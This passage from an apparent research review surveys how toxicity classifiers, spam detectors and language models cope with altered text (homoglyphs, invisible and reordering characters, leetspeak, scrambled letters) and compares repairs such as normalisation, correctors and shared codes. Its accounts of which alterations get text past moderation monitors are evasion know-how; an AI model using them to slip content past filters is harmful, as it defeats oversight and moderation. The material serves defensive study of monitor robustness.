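The researchers then tried to protect the models by training them on altered text, giving them vectors based on the characters' images, or replacing each unusual character with the most similar ordinary one before the models processed the text. They also combined the first two methods.

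| Shield | Result with replacements chosen by name |
| --- | --- |
| Training on altered text | Chunking gained 17 percentage points with half the characters replaced; pronunciation did not improve |
| Vectors based on images | Large gain for pronunciation, slight losses for word classes and chunking |
| Both together | Better than either alone; word classes gained about 20 points with half the characters replaced, against 12 from training alone |
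| Conversion to ordinary characters | Worse than the combination, except on toxic comments |

Conversion worked best on letters with added marks, where it restored performance almost to the level of clean text. It slightly reduced performance on unaltered text, probably because English writing contains some foreign characters that belong there. This test was harder for the training shield, because the altered characters in its training text came from the image lists, while those in the test came from the name lists.

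No shield closed the gap. With 90% of characters replaced, even the combination left chunking at less than 60% of its clean score.

### Copying out and classifying

The annotators copied out sentences, while the models labelled words, sounds and comments. A 7% error rate on one task and an 82% loss on another are in different units, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much better people are. The annotators also read news sentences and never judged whether a comment was toxic.

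The study still supports the narrower conclusion that people got past the alterations and the models largely did not. Someone who has written out the original sentence can judge it as well as if it had arrived unaltered. Each model's loss is measured against its own score on the clean version of the same text, so general weakness at the task can't explain the loss. The scores don't show whether the models failed to recover the words or recovered them and then handled them badly.

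Comparing results within each group avoids the problem that people and models did different tasks. People found added marks much easier than replacements chosen by name. The models' losses were almost identical for both, so the models were not using whatever made added marks easy for people.

The annotators also had the advantage that they had probably seen accented letters and leetspeak before and knew they were supposed to undo the alterations. The unshielded models had no such preparation. Part of the gap was therefore due to experience, which is consistent with the improvement from training on altered text. LEGIT's later judgements confirm that much visually altered text is legible, though they too come from a different task.

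### HateCheck's spelling tests

A fairer comparison would ask people and models the same question. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) did this with 3,728 short texts, which a model had to label as hateful or not. The texts form 29 tests, each for one ability, and five of these contain misspelled hateful texts. The researchers tried two versions of BERT, a neural language model, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The figures are percentages of hateful texts that each system caught, and the last two rows combine the results of the individual tests.

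| Hateful texts | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Leetspeak | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| All 760 misspelled texts | 56.7 | 47.1 | 76.4 | 13.3 |
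| The other 1,803 hateful texts | 83.5 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 7.2 |

Perspective missed about 5% of the normally spelled hateful texts and 24% of the misspelled ones. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since the two groups do not contain exactly the same sentences. SiftNinja labeled nearly everything harmless, so its results are little help in measuring the effect of misspelling.

Ten trained annotators did the same task, with five judging each text. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 of the original 3,901 texts. The researchers do not report how many of the 22 came from each test, but even if all of them were misspelled, at least four of the five annotators were right on more than 97% of the misspelled texts. This is better evidence than VIPER's that people judge altered text correctly where classifiers fail, at least for short texts with mild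 alterations.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) states that Perspective had not significantly improved since 2017, and reports that Google advised against using it for automated moderation. The first claim seems too harsh on Perspective's handling of misspellings, because it caught most of HateCheck's misspelled texts in December 2020. However, Röttger and colleagues used fixed texts in HateCheck and did not keep altering each one until it got through. *Not-in-Perspective* is also mainly about negation, which Perspective still handled poorly in HateCheck, correctly passing only 3.8% of texts that negate a hateful statement.

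Later models have closed much of the gap on these tests. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reported that ChatGPT recognised 99% to 100% of the misspelled English texts in four spelling tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three openly available models with several definitions of hate speech. On leetspeak, Llama 3 missed 5.9%, Flan-T5 22.2% and Mistral 27.0%, compared with 31.8% for Perspective in 2020. Mistral also missed 33.0% of texts with added spaces, more than Perspective's 26.0%. Llama 3 had a low miss rate, but it also wrongly flagged 93.8% of texts that quoted hate in order to condemn it.

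In October 2026, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. That is roughly 80 errors. Even if all of the errors were on misspelled texts, the model would have caught about nine in ten of those texts. BART, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.407, the same as a program that calls every text hateful, so its score doesn't show how well it handles misspellings. The test cases have been public for years, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

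### Changes that readers cannot see

HateCheck and VIPER used alterations that a reader would notice. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied changes that leave the text looking the same or almost the same. Besides homoglyphs, they used invisible characters, control characters that change the order in which letters are displayed, and characters that remove neighbouring letters from the display. A model receives all of these characters, including the letters that the screen no longer shows.

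This removes the usual trade-off for the writer. If the reader sees the original text, *h* doesn't change, so any fall in *d* is a gain. Experiments with human readers are also unnecessary, provided the text displays as intended. But display varies between fonts and programs, and the deletion characters are often lost in copying and pasting.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems for translation, toxicity detection and other tasks, making up to five changes to each text. All eight were vulnerable to at least some of the changes. A single change could significantly reduce performance, and three could make most of the systems useless. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokenizer discarded them.

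These results are close to the worst case, because a search program chose the changes by repeatedly querying the system under attack, which an ordinary user might not be able to do. What a real writer could achieve therefore lies between VIPER's random replacements and the search in *Bad Characters*.

The researchers also tried converting the text to an image and having a program read it back before translation. This undid all of the invisible characters, reordering and deletions, and most of the homoglyphs, but it lowered translation scores on unaltered text by 6.2%. The defence works because the translation is then based on what appears on the screen, which is also what a human reader sees.

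Small and specialised classifiers have remained vulnerable. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), existing toxicity detectors lost between 10 and 45 percentage points of accuracy on altered text, and OpenAI's moderation service was 50.8% accurate on homoglyphs, about as good as guessing. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that homoglyphs and invisible characters sent by text message reach phones intact and can help spam evade detectors. Creanga and Dinu (2026) report in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* that homoglyphs got 41% of machine-written texts past a detector based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The detector had caught all of those texts before they were altered.

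## Repairs for text classifiers and what they cost

Developers can help a classifier handle altered text by cleaning the text first, by changing how the classifier represents words, or by training it on altered examples. Each repair discards some information or makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary writing, so its value depends partly on how much of the text is altered.

### Standard forms for characters

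Unicode often allows the same text to be stored in more than one way. The letter ü can be a single character or a u followed by a separate pair of dots, and the standard treats the two as equivalent. Normalisation converts both to the same sequence. One form, NFD, splits accented letters into a letter and its marks. Another, NFKC, joins them and also replaces many styled characters with plain ones, so the wide letters in ｂａｋｅｒ become "baker".

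*TokSuite* compares 14 language models that share a design and a mix of training text and differ only in their tokenizers. On English questions written in styled characters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average. The model whose tokenizer applied NFKC lost the least, 11%, but it can't write styled characters or tell them from plain ones. This is usually acceptable in a monitor, which only has to read, though NFKC also turns 10² into 102.

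NFKC does not change a Cyrillic а, because it is a separate letter, not a styled Latin one. For such look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard 39 defines a string's "skeleton", made by using a table to replace each character with a stand-in shared by its look-alikes. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are the same. The next table applies this procedure to two versions of "café". The second contains a Cyrillic а, an invisible character and an accent stored as a separate character.

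| Step | First string | Second string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | c, a, f, é | c, Cyrillic а, invisible character, f, e, accent |
| 1. Split accented letters | c, a, f, e, accent | c, Cyrillic а, invisible character, f, e, accent |
| 2. Remove invisible characters | c, a, f, e, accent | c, Cyrillic а, f, e, accent |
| 3. Replace each character with its stand-in | c, a, f, e, accent | c, a, f, e, accent |
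| 4. Split accented letters again | No change | No change |

Step 4 handles any stand-in that is itself an accented letter. The full procedure also begins by putting the characters in the order a screen would show them, which deals with hidden characters that change that order.

Skeletons are meant for comparing strings, so a monitor can compare the skeleton of a message with the skeletons of words on a list. They are poor input for a classifier trained on normal English because they are full of strange spellings. For example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, which turns "page 15" into "page l5". Skeletons also do little against leetspeak, since the skeleton of "b1ke" is "blke", which doesn't match "bike".

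The two methods don't always agree. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the software developer paultendo, compares NFKC with a look-alike table of about 6,565 characters. In one of the 31 disagreements, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into s, while the skeleton turns it into f. A monitor that uses both can therefore get different results depending on which it applies first.

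### Correcting words before classification

Character tables can't help with "bkaer", because every character in it is already standard. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) describes a spelling corrector that imitates human tolerance for scrambled letters. For each word, its neural network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of the letters in between. "University" and "Uinervtisy" both become a U, a y, two i's and one each of n, v, e, r, s and t. The network then predicts the intended word from this input and the words before it.

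The semi-character network restored 98.96% of words with scrambled inner letters, while Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, restored 57.15%. A network that read the letters in sequence restored 17.17% and turned "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" into "Cambridge Minority". The semi-character network's accuracy fell to 85.74% when a letter was missing, partly because deleting a letter can produce another word, as when "place" becomes "pace".

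This test suited the network, because the first and last letters never changed. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, also object that the test covered only words in the network's vocabulary. They put an improved version of the network in front of BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. An attacking program swapped, dropped, added or mistyped one inner letter, trying every possibility until BERT's classification changed. The table gives the percentage of reviews that BERT still classified correctly.

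| Defence | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on randomly altered reviews | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on alterations that had fooled BERT | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Corrector, leaving unknown words alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Corrector, with a second, larger model for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
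| Corrector, replacing unknown words with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the attacker can try many changes and needs only one to work. In a small check, people identified the right sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The corrector that wrote "a" for unknown words got 10.6% of words wrong, but it protected BERT slightly better than the most accurate version, which used a second model and got 6.9% wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of options left to the attacker. If every misspelling of a word leads to a different correction, the attacker can try them all on the classifier. Leaving unknown words alone produced about 30 distinct results for every 100 misspellings, while writing "a" produced about 11.

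Replacing unknown words with "a" reduced accuracy more in a second task, judging whether two sentences meant the same. Accuracy on 200 unaltered pairs fell from 89% to 84% because the corrector changed some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone did not reduce accuracy on these pairs, and accuracy was still 84.5% when the attacker changed one letter.

### When "form" and "from" look the same

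A model that ignores the order of inner letters treats "form" and "from" as the same word. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how much this matters in English. They put the inner letters of every word into alphabetical order, so that "baker" and "bkaer" both became "baekr", and looked for different words that ended up the same.

The British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, contains 1,094,782 different strings, of which 1,372, or about one in 800, merged with another. That proportion understates the problem, because most of the strings are rare, while those that merged include "from", "there", "three" and "could". The merged strings occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is roughly one word in every 40 of running text.

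Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Given sentences with one of these words blanked out, BERT chose the right candidate 96.58% of the time. At that accuracy, a reader who ignored inner letter order would mistake about one word in 1,200. The error rate could be higher in scrambled text, since the rest of each test sentence was spelled correctly. Always choosing the more common word would also do well on pairs as uneven in frequency as "from" and "form". BERT was right less than half the time on "spectre" and "sceptre" (39.1%) and on "enquire" and "Enrique" (47.5%).

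Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch and tested them on eight language tasks. The version trained on normal text scored 0.712 on average, and the one trained on text with sorted inner letters scored 0.675. With four times as much training, the second version reached 0.709, so sorting preserved most of the information but made it slower to learn. The normal version got no extra training, however, and might have improved too.

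English is probably a favourable case for ignoring letter order. Many Hebrew roots differ from each other only in the order of their consonants, so this repair would merge far more words that matter.

### One code for many spellings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, took a different approach and gave similar words a shared code. The classifier receives only the codes, so it can't react to a misspelling that leaves the code unchanged. The method works as follows:

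1. Take the 100,000 most common words and find the misspellings that one change to an inner letter can produce.
2. Link any two words that share a misspelling. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", for example.
3. Sort the words into groups and give each group one code.
4. Give a misspelling the code of the most common word it could have come from. Treat anything else as unknown.
5. Train an ordinary classifier on the codes.

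The difficulty lies in the third step. If all linked words share a group, no single misspelling can change a word's code, but chains of links put "at" and "about" together and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. If every word has its own group, the classifier loses nothing but has little protection. Jones and colleagues chose groups that balanced the two aims by maximising

*γF* + (1 − *γ*)*S*,

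where *S* is higher when a word's misspellings lead to fewer codes, *F* is higher when words remain distinct, and *γ* sets the balance. They used 0.3 for *γ*.

Both terms give common words more weight. Suppose that "at" makes up 99% of a group's use and "abet" 1%. In the formula for *F*, the penalty for a word is the squared distance between the word and its group's weighted average. For "at" this is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, and for "abet" it is 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96. Weighted by use, the total is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for two equally common words. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones. The classifier then treats the shared code much like "at", so it makes its mistakes on sentences that contain "abet".

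The codes also make it possible to guarantee how a classifier will handle every allowed change to most sentences. If an attacker may make one change in each word, a sentence as short as "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 altered versions, too many to test. After encoding, most sentences have only a handful, so a program can check them all. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks.

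| System | Unaltered text | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on altered text | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with shared codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The last figure is the accuracy against the worst possible alteration of each sentence. The others come from a limited search, so a better attacker could lower them. Against arbitrary scrambling of words' inner letters, a version of the codes built for this guaranteed 81.4% accuracy, while a limited attack cut plain BERT to 15.7%.

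The codes cost 10.1 percentage points on unaltered text and gain 64.7 points under attack. If a share *s* of all texts is under attack, they raise overall accuracy only when

64.7*s* > 10.1(1 − *s*),

that is, when *s* is above about 13.5%. The 0.35% of disguised restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues found would fall far short of this. A monitor that missed disguised threats might still justify the loss, since a missed threat can do more harm than several wrongly flagged messages.

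### Models that read bytes or pixels

A model that reads bytes has no tokenizer to break a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces. In *TokSuite*, the byte-reading model lost 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with 11% for the average model. Across all the alterations, however, it lost 22%, compared with 24% for the average model. The model that lost the least, 17%, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tokenizer designed to split a word the same way wherever it appears. Splitting words consistently may therefore matter as much as the size of the pieces.

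Reading bytes also takes more computation, because the same text is split into many more units. The 100 billion tokens used for training covered about 471 gigabytes of text with one of the large vocabularies but only about 100 gigabytes with bytes.

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, avoided some of this expense by converting existing language models from the Llama and Qwen families. They tested them on choosing the best of four endings for a passage, with five kinds of alteration such as dropped characters, repeated characters and spaces between letters. Since guessing gives 25%, they measured robustness by

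100 × (accuracy on altered text − 25) ÷ (accuracy on unaltered text − 25).

Converting Llama and Qwen to read bytes brought no overall benefit in robustness. The original Llama model scored 73.76% on unaltered text and 54.10% on altered text, which gives a robustness of 59.7, compared with 59.1 for the version that read bytes. Qwen's robustness was 68.3 before conversion and 65.8 after. One reason is that the converted models had learned to group bytes at the spaces between words, so extra spaces between letters made them treat each letter as a group.

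Bytes had an advantage only after training on altered text, and it was small. The byte version of Llama reached 69.9, compared with 68.7 for the token version. On text with spaces between the letters, the byte version's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.1%, while the token version stayed at 46.6%. The token version did slightly better on dropped characters, repeated characters and random capitals. The converted models had learned to imitate models that read tokens, so one trained on bytes from the start might behave differently.

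Giving a model pictures of text brings its input closer to what a person sees. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, built a small language model that receives each token as a picture, 50 pixels wide and 20 high. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph barely changes the picture, so the model receives nearly the same input. They compared it with a model of similar size that processed tokens in the usual way.

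The first measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Replacing half the characters in English passages raised the pixel model's perplexity from 139 to 485. The token model's rose from 269 to 79,457, which is worse than if it had treated all 32,001 entries in its vocabulary as equally likely.

On film reviews, heavy alteration lowered accuracy by 0.3 for the pixel model and 0.6 for the token model. The second figure is odd, because it leaves accuracy at 0.4 at most, and guessing between two labels should score about 0.5. It is plausible that the pixel model lost less accuracy, but both models were small and trained for five hours on one processor, so the experiment can't show how large pixel and token models would compare.

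Reading text as pixels mainly helps a classifier handle changes to the shapes of letters. A picture of "bkaer" still differs from a picture of "baker", so the classifier must learn to tolerate swapped letters in some other way.

### Training on altered text

Adding altered text to the training data needs no new model. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to do it. One is to train a general model on altered examples. The other is to use a particular model's internals to calculate which changes would damage it most. The second method is hard to apply to models like BERT because the usual calculation needs the number of tokens to stay the same, and a misspelling can change it.

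In the experiment with film reviews, training on altered text hardly helped. BERT learned its altered training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled words it had not seen misspelled. Learning that "beuatiful" is favourable does little to help a model interpret "dwnbeat", because the two share no tokens. Jones and colleagues added four of the millions or more possible altered versions of each training sentence, which raised accuracy under attack only from 6.6% to 12.2%.

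A corrector does much better than a classifier trained on the same kind of damaged text, probably because it learns to recover the original words. The classifier receives only a label for a whole review, such as "positive", which doesn't identify the misspelled word or its correct spelling. The corrector can also train on any text, because it needs no labels.

New kinds of alteration cause further errors, as they did in Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems and in the models that Eger and colleagues tried to shield from VIPER. Seth and colleagues found legible alterations well beyond VIPER's, so a developer who trains on every known alteration is still likely to miss some that people can read.

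### The cost to honest writers

People write unusual text for many reasons unrelated to monitors, and some of the most suspicious-looking characters are part of correct spelling. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Persian spellings of "a letter" and "names of" differ only by an invisible character that separates two letters. The skeleton procedure deletes that character. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka also needs an invisible character to display properly.

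Ordinary words can fail a look-alike test because some, such as "scope" and "circle", can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium warns that a test for such imitations is likely to flag many legitimate strings in either alphabet. The table of look-alike characters also makes the test too broad. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the test treats the first and third as alike, even if people can easily tell them apart.

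Repairs that recover words damage names most. A corrector may replace an unfamiliar name with a common word, and a method that uses shared codes may give both the same code. Both methods work best for people whose vocabulary matches the training text.

Few studies have measured how often these defences produce false positives. Among the earlier ones, Chromium's rules for web addresses affected very few names, while Lee and Ng's classifier for disguised spam flagged 16% of normal lines. The figures for later repairs measure lost accuracy, such as the 10.1 points for shared codes. They come from tasks such as comparing sentences and count false positives and false negatives together, so they don't show how often a monitor would flag a harmless message.

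None of these repair studies measured how often a monitor wrongly flags dialect, second-language or dyslexic spelling. The nearest evidence is from *TokSuite*, which tested question answering. Its models lost 31% of their accuracy on average when people typed languages such as Turkish on a foreign keyboard or wrote Chinese or Persian in Latin letters. A monitor that understands such writing poorly could flag harmless text or miss harmful text.

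Some repairs may help people who misspell words or write in dialect. A corrector that recovers "friend" from "freind" makes the classifier more likely to judge the message fairly. However, correctors usually train on random changes and may handle real mistakes less well, since these often follow the sound of a word or the grammar of another language. Pixel models may handle dialect better. Yang and colleagues cite work by Muñoz-Ortiz and others in which visual representations captured varied dialect spellings better than text-only models did.

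A monitor can avoid some of the damage by checking both the original text and a repaired copy, and flagging the message if either looks harmful. It then catches everything it would have caught without the repair. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless originals and 1% of harmless repaired copies, it flags between 1% and 2% of harmless messages. The additional false positives come only from messages that the repair changed, including those with unusual names and spellings.

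## Language models learn to read damaged text, 2023 to 2026

By 2024, GPT-4 had read text in which almost no word kept its usual tokens. One might have expected it to fail, because misspellings seemed to defeat neural classifiers by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, and large language models use the same kind of tokenizer. GPT-3 had struggled with the look-alike characters in LEGIT, and in 2024 Chai and colleagues still treated broken tokens as a weakness of language models in general.

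### GPT-4 and scrambled news

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave language models scrambled sentences from news stories. The stories dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The researchers scrambled words in three ways and left numbers alone:

- They kept the first and last letters and shuffled the rest, as in the Cambridge email.
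- They kept only the first letter and shuffled the rest.
- They shuffled all the letters, in 20%, 50% or 100% of the words.

In one task, the model had to write out the original sentence. Cao and colleagues scored the answers by edit distance, the count of single-character edits that Eger and colleagues also used. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

(distance before − distance after) ÷ distance before.

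Both distances are measured from the original sentence. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.) Suppose the original is "baker sold seven" and the scrambled version is "bkaer slod seevn". Each swap takes two edits to undo, so the distance before the model's answer is 6. If the model answers "baker sold seen", one letter is missing and the distance after is 1. The recovery rate is (6 − 1) ÷ 6, or 83%. A model that makes the text worse gets a negative rate, and some of the models did.

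GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% for all three kinds of scrambling, even with every letter of every word shuffled. It fell below 95% only when the researchers scrambled just 20% of the words, probably because a small error lowers the rate more when there is less damage to repair. The other models did almost as well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but most did much worse when those letters were scrambled too.

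The second task was to answer questions about the scrambled sentences. Some questions can be answered without the sentence, so Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy with random letters in place of the real ones. They used this as a baseline and calculated how much of the gain from normal sentences remained after scrambling. With the letters in every word fully shuffled, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the gain. For example, if its accuracy were 95% with normal sentences and 50% at baseline, it would answer 50 + 0.878 × 45 = 89.5% of the questions correctly with scrambled sentences.

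On algebra problems, full shuffling lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. Cao and colleagues could only guess why GPT-4 handled shuffled text better, since OpenAI had not published even the model's size. They suggested that it might have trained on a lot of text containing errors or on repairing damaged text, or that the ability might come with scale.

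### Which scrambles are hardest

*Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on more kinds of scrambling. The table gives the percentage of grade-school maths problems that each of five of these models solved.

| Model | Normal text | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Words spelled backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 59.3 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
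| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.0 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 97.0 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.3 | 79.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |

Llama solved more of the normal problems than GPT-4o but far fewer of the backwards ones, so skill at a task is a poor predictor of skill at reading damaged versions of it. GPT-4o kept 87.8% of its normal accuracy on average across all the alterations, which included changes to the order of words and sentences. This figure matches Cao and colleagues' only by coincidence, because the two measures are different.

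Scrambling the beginnings of words usually did more harm than scrambling the ends, as it does for people. Scrambling the inner letters lowered Llama's score to 88.0%, while scrambling the beginnings lowered it only to 93.5%, probably because a long word has many inner letters to move. The results therefore don't establish Yu and colleagues' other conclusion, that inner letters matter least to the models.

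On yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-4o did slightly better with altered text than with normal text. Yu and colleagues call results like this misleadingly optimistic. A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and it may need only a few words of the passage to answer one. The maths problems are a better test of reading because one misread word can change the answer.

Altered text also takes longer to process. Scrambling inner letters increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's input tokens by 46.5%, and its answers took 18% longer. People slowed down by 11% in Rayner and colleagues' experiment with swapped inner letters, although that experiment altered fewer of the words.

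### Splitting words without misspelling them

Scrambling a word changes both its spelling and its tokens, so a model's failure could come from either. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* by leaving the spelling of maths problems intact but forcing the tokenizer to give the model one token per character. They also altered the problems by shuffling all the letters in every word of three or more letters, or by inserting invisible characters after each visible one. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. All the models answered directly except DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length first.

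| Model | Normal text | One token per character | All letters shuffled | One invisible character after each | Three after each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 94.8 | | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 94.1 | 91.4 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 93.6 | 88.3 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

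Splitting every word into single letters lowered the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by less than 3 percentage points, and splitting each word at a random point lowered it by 0.6. Shuffling the letters lowered it by 53 points. Broken tokens therefore account for little of the damage in a model of this size. Very small models, however, do need familiar tokens. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when each character became its own token. BERT and the other classifiers that failed on misspelled text were also small.

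Model families differed as strikingly as model sizes. Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many parameters as the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but solved less than a quarter as many problems when an invisible character followed each visible one. But when Zhuo and colleagues gave 30% of the words four typing errors each, Llama solved 62.5% of the problems, while even the largest Qwen3 model solved only 50.3% when answering directly.

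With four errors in every word, no model solved more than 16%. Shuffling keeps every letter, whereas a typing error can delete or replace one. In the reading experiments, people also coped much better with swapped letters than with replaced ones.

Tokenization did cause trouble in one experiment by Zhuo and colleagues. When they inserted the same visible letter after every character, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted the letter twice. The tokenizer had often merged the added letter with a real one, hiding the real letter in an unrelated token. Forcing one token per character removed the anomaly. Models seem to cope well with words split into too many tokens, but badly with tokens that mix real and added letters.

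### How a model puts a word back together

In their study of word recovery, Yang and colleagues showed that language models rebuild words from single characters. They also tested whether the models use the rebuilt words. A language model holds a vector for every token position at each layer of its network, and the researchers compared these vectors with those of the words in the model's vocabulary. At the best layer of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, about 96% of the original tokens were among the five closest matches for at least one position in the text.

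They then removed the part of each vector that pointed towards the rebuilt word. Removing it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while removing it only in the later layers made little difference. The model therefore seems to build the word early, use it to work out the meaning, and then no longer need it. Blocking letters of the same word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy.

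The recovery score poorly predicts which models lose the least accuracy. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 51% to 55% on the four sets of questions but lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored higher, at 56% to 71%, but lost more than 30 points. Some models may represent rebuilt words in a form that this measure doesn't detect.

### Rewriting the text before answering

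When the spelling is intact and only the tokens are broken, models answer without mentioning anything odd. Zhuo and colleagues found no attempts to reconstruct the text in the models' written reasoning. When the text itself is altered, models often write out a clean version before answering. The next table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a correct clean version when an invisible character followed each visible one.

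| Instructions | Wrote out the problem correctly | Solved, of those | Solved overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None about the alteration | 22% | 93% | 44% |
| Told to remove the invisible characters first | 82% | 76% | 68% |
| Shown one worked example | 88% | 85% | 79% |

With no special instructions, the model solved 28% of the problems that it wrote out incorrectly and 33% of those that it didn't write out at all. Simple problems may be easier both to copy and to solve, so this difference alone doesn't show that rewriting helps. The gains from the instructions are better evidence, although the instructions also told the model what was wrong with the text. Llama 3.1 improved even more with a worked example, from 10.0% to 50.8%. Qwen3 itself sorted the answers by whether the rewriting was correct, incorrect or missing, so the shares in the table are approximate.

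Yu and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's ability to restore damaged text and its use of that ability when solving problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 5.8% of problems with words spelled backwards, but scored 68.1% when asked to restore them. A developer might therefore improve a monitor by having it write out the plain text before judging the message.

Zhuo and colleagues think it unlikely that the models write out the clean text by following a rule, such as copying every second character. A model following such a rule would probably produce the text letter by letter, but the models produced it in ordinary tokens. A rule would also work equally well on long and short texts. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant story before each problem, Qwen3's accuracy with invisible characters fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, although its accuracy on normal text barely changed. The model seems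 to filter out the noise internally but imperfectly, and to do so less reliably as the noise accumulates.

### The word itself and the words around it

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Word Form Matters* whether language models use the rest of a sentence to work out an unclear word, as people do. They scrambled one long word in a passage, such as "relationship", to different degrees and replaced anywhere from none to all of the surrounding words with blanks. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vector for the original word and its vector for the last piece of the scrambled one. Cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

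In the Llama models they studied most closely, the similarity came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. The results were almost the same with full, partial or no context, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Certain parts of the network specialised in combining the pieces of a word, and they became more active as the scrambling got worse.

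Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the form of a word in a fairly fixed way, whereas people switch to context when the form is not enough. They did not test any readers and took their claim about people from earlier research. Their account of that research also depends on the idea that people recognise words by overall shape, which the experiment with faint print contradicts.

The finding about models is narrow. The test words had at least ten letters, and few long words have an anagram that is also a word. "Relatinioshp" is almost certainly "relationship", so context adds little. Context would matter more for a scramble like "slat", which could be "salt" or "last". Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector for the scrambled word can't reflect anything that comes after it. A model could still use later words when it writes its answer, but this experiment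 would not detect that.

### Ordinary typing errors

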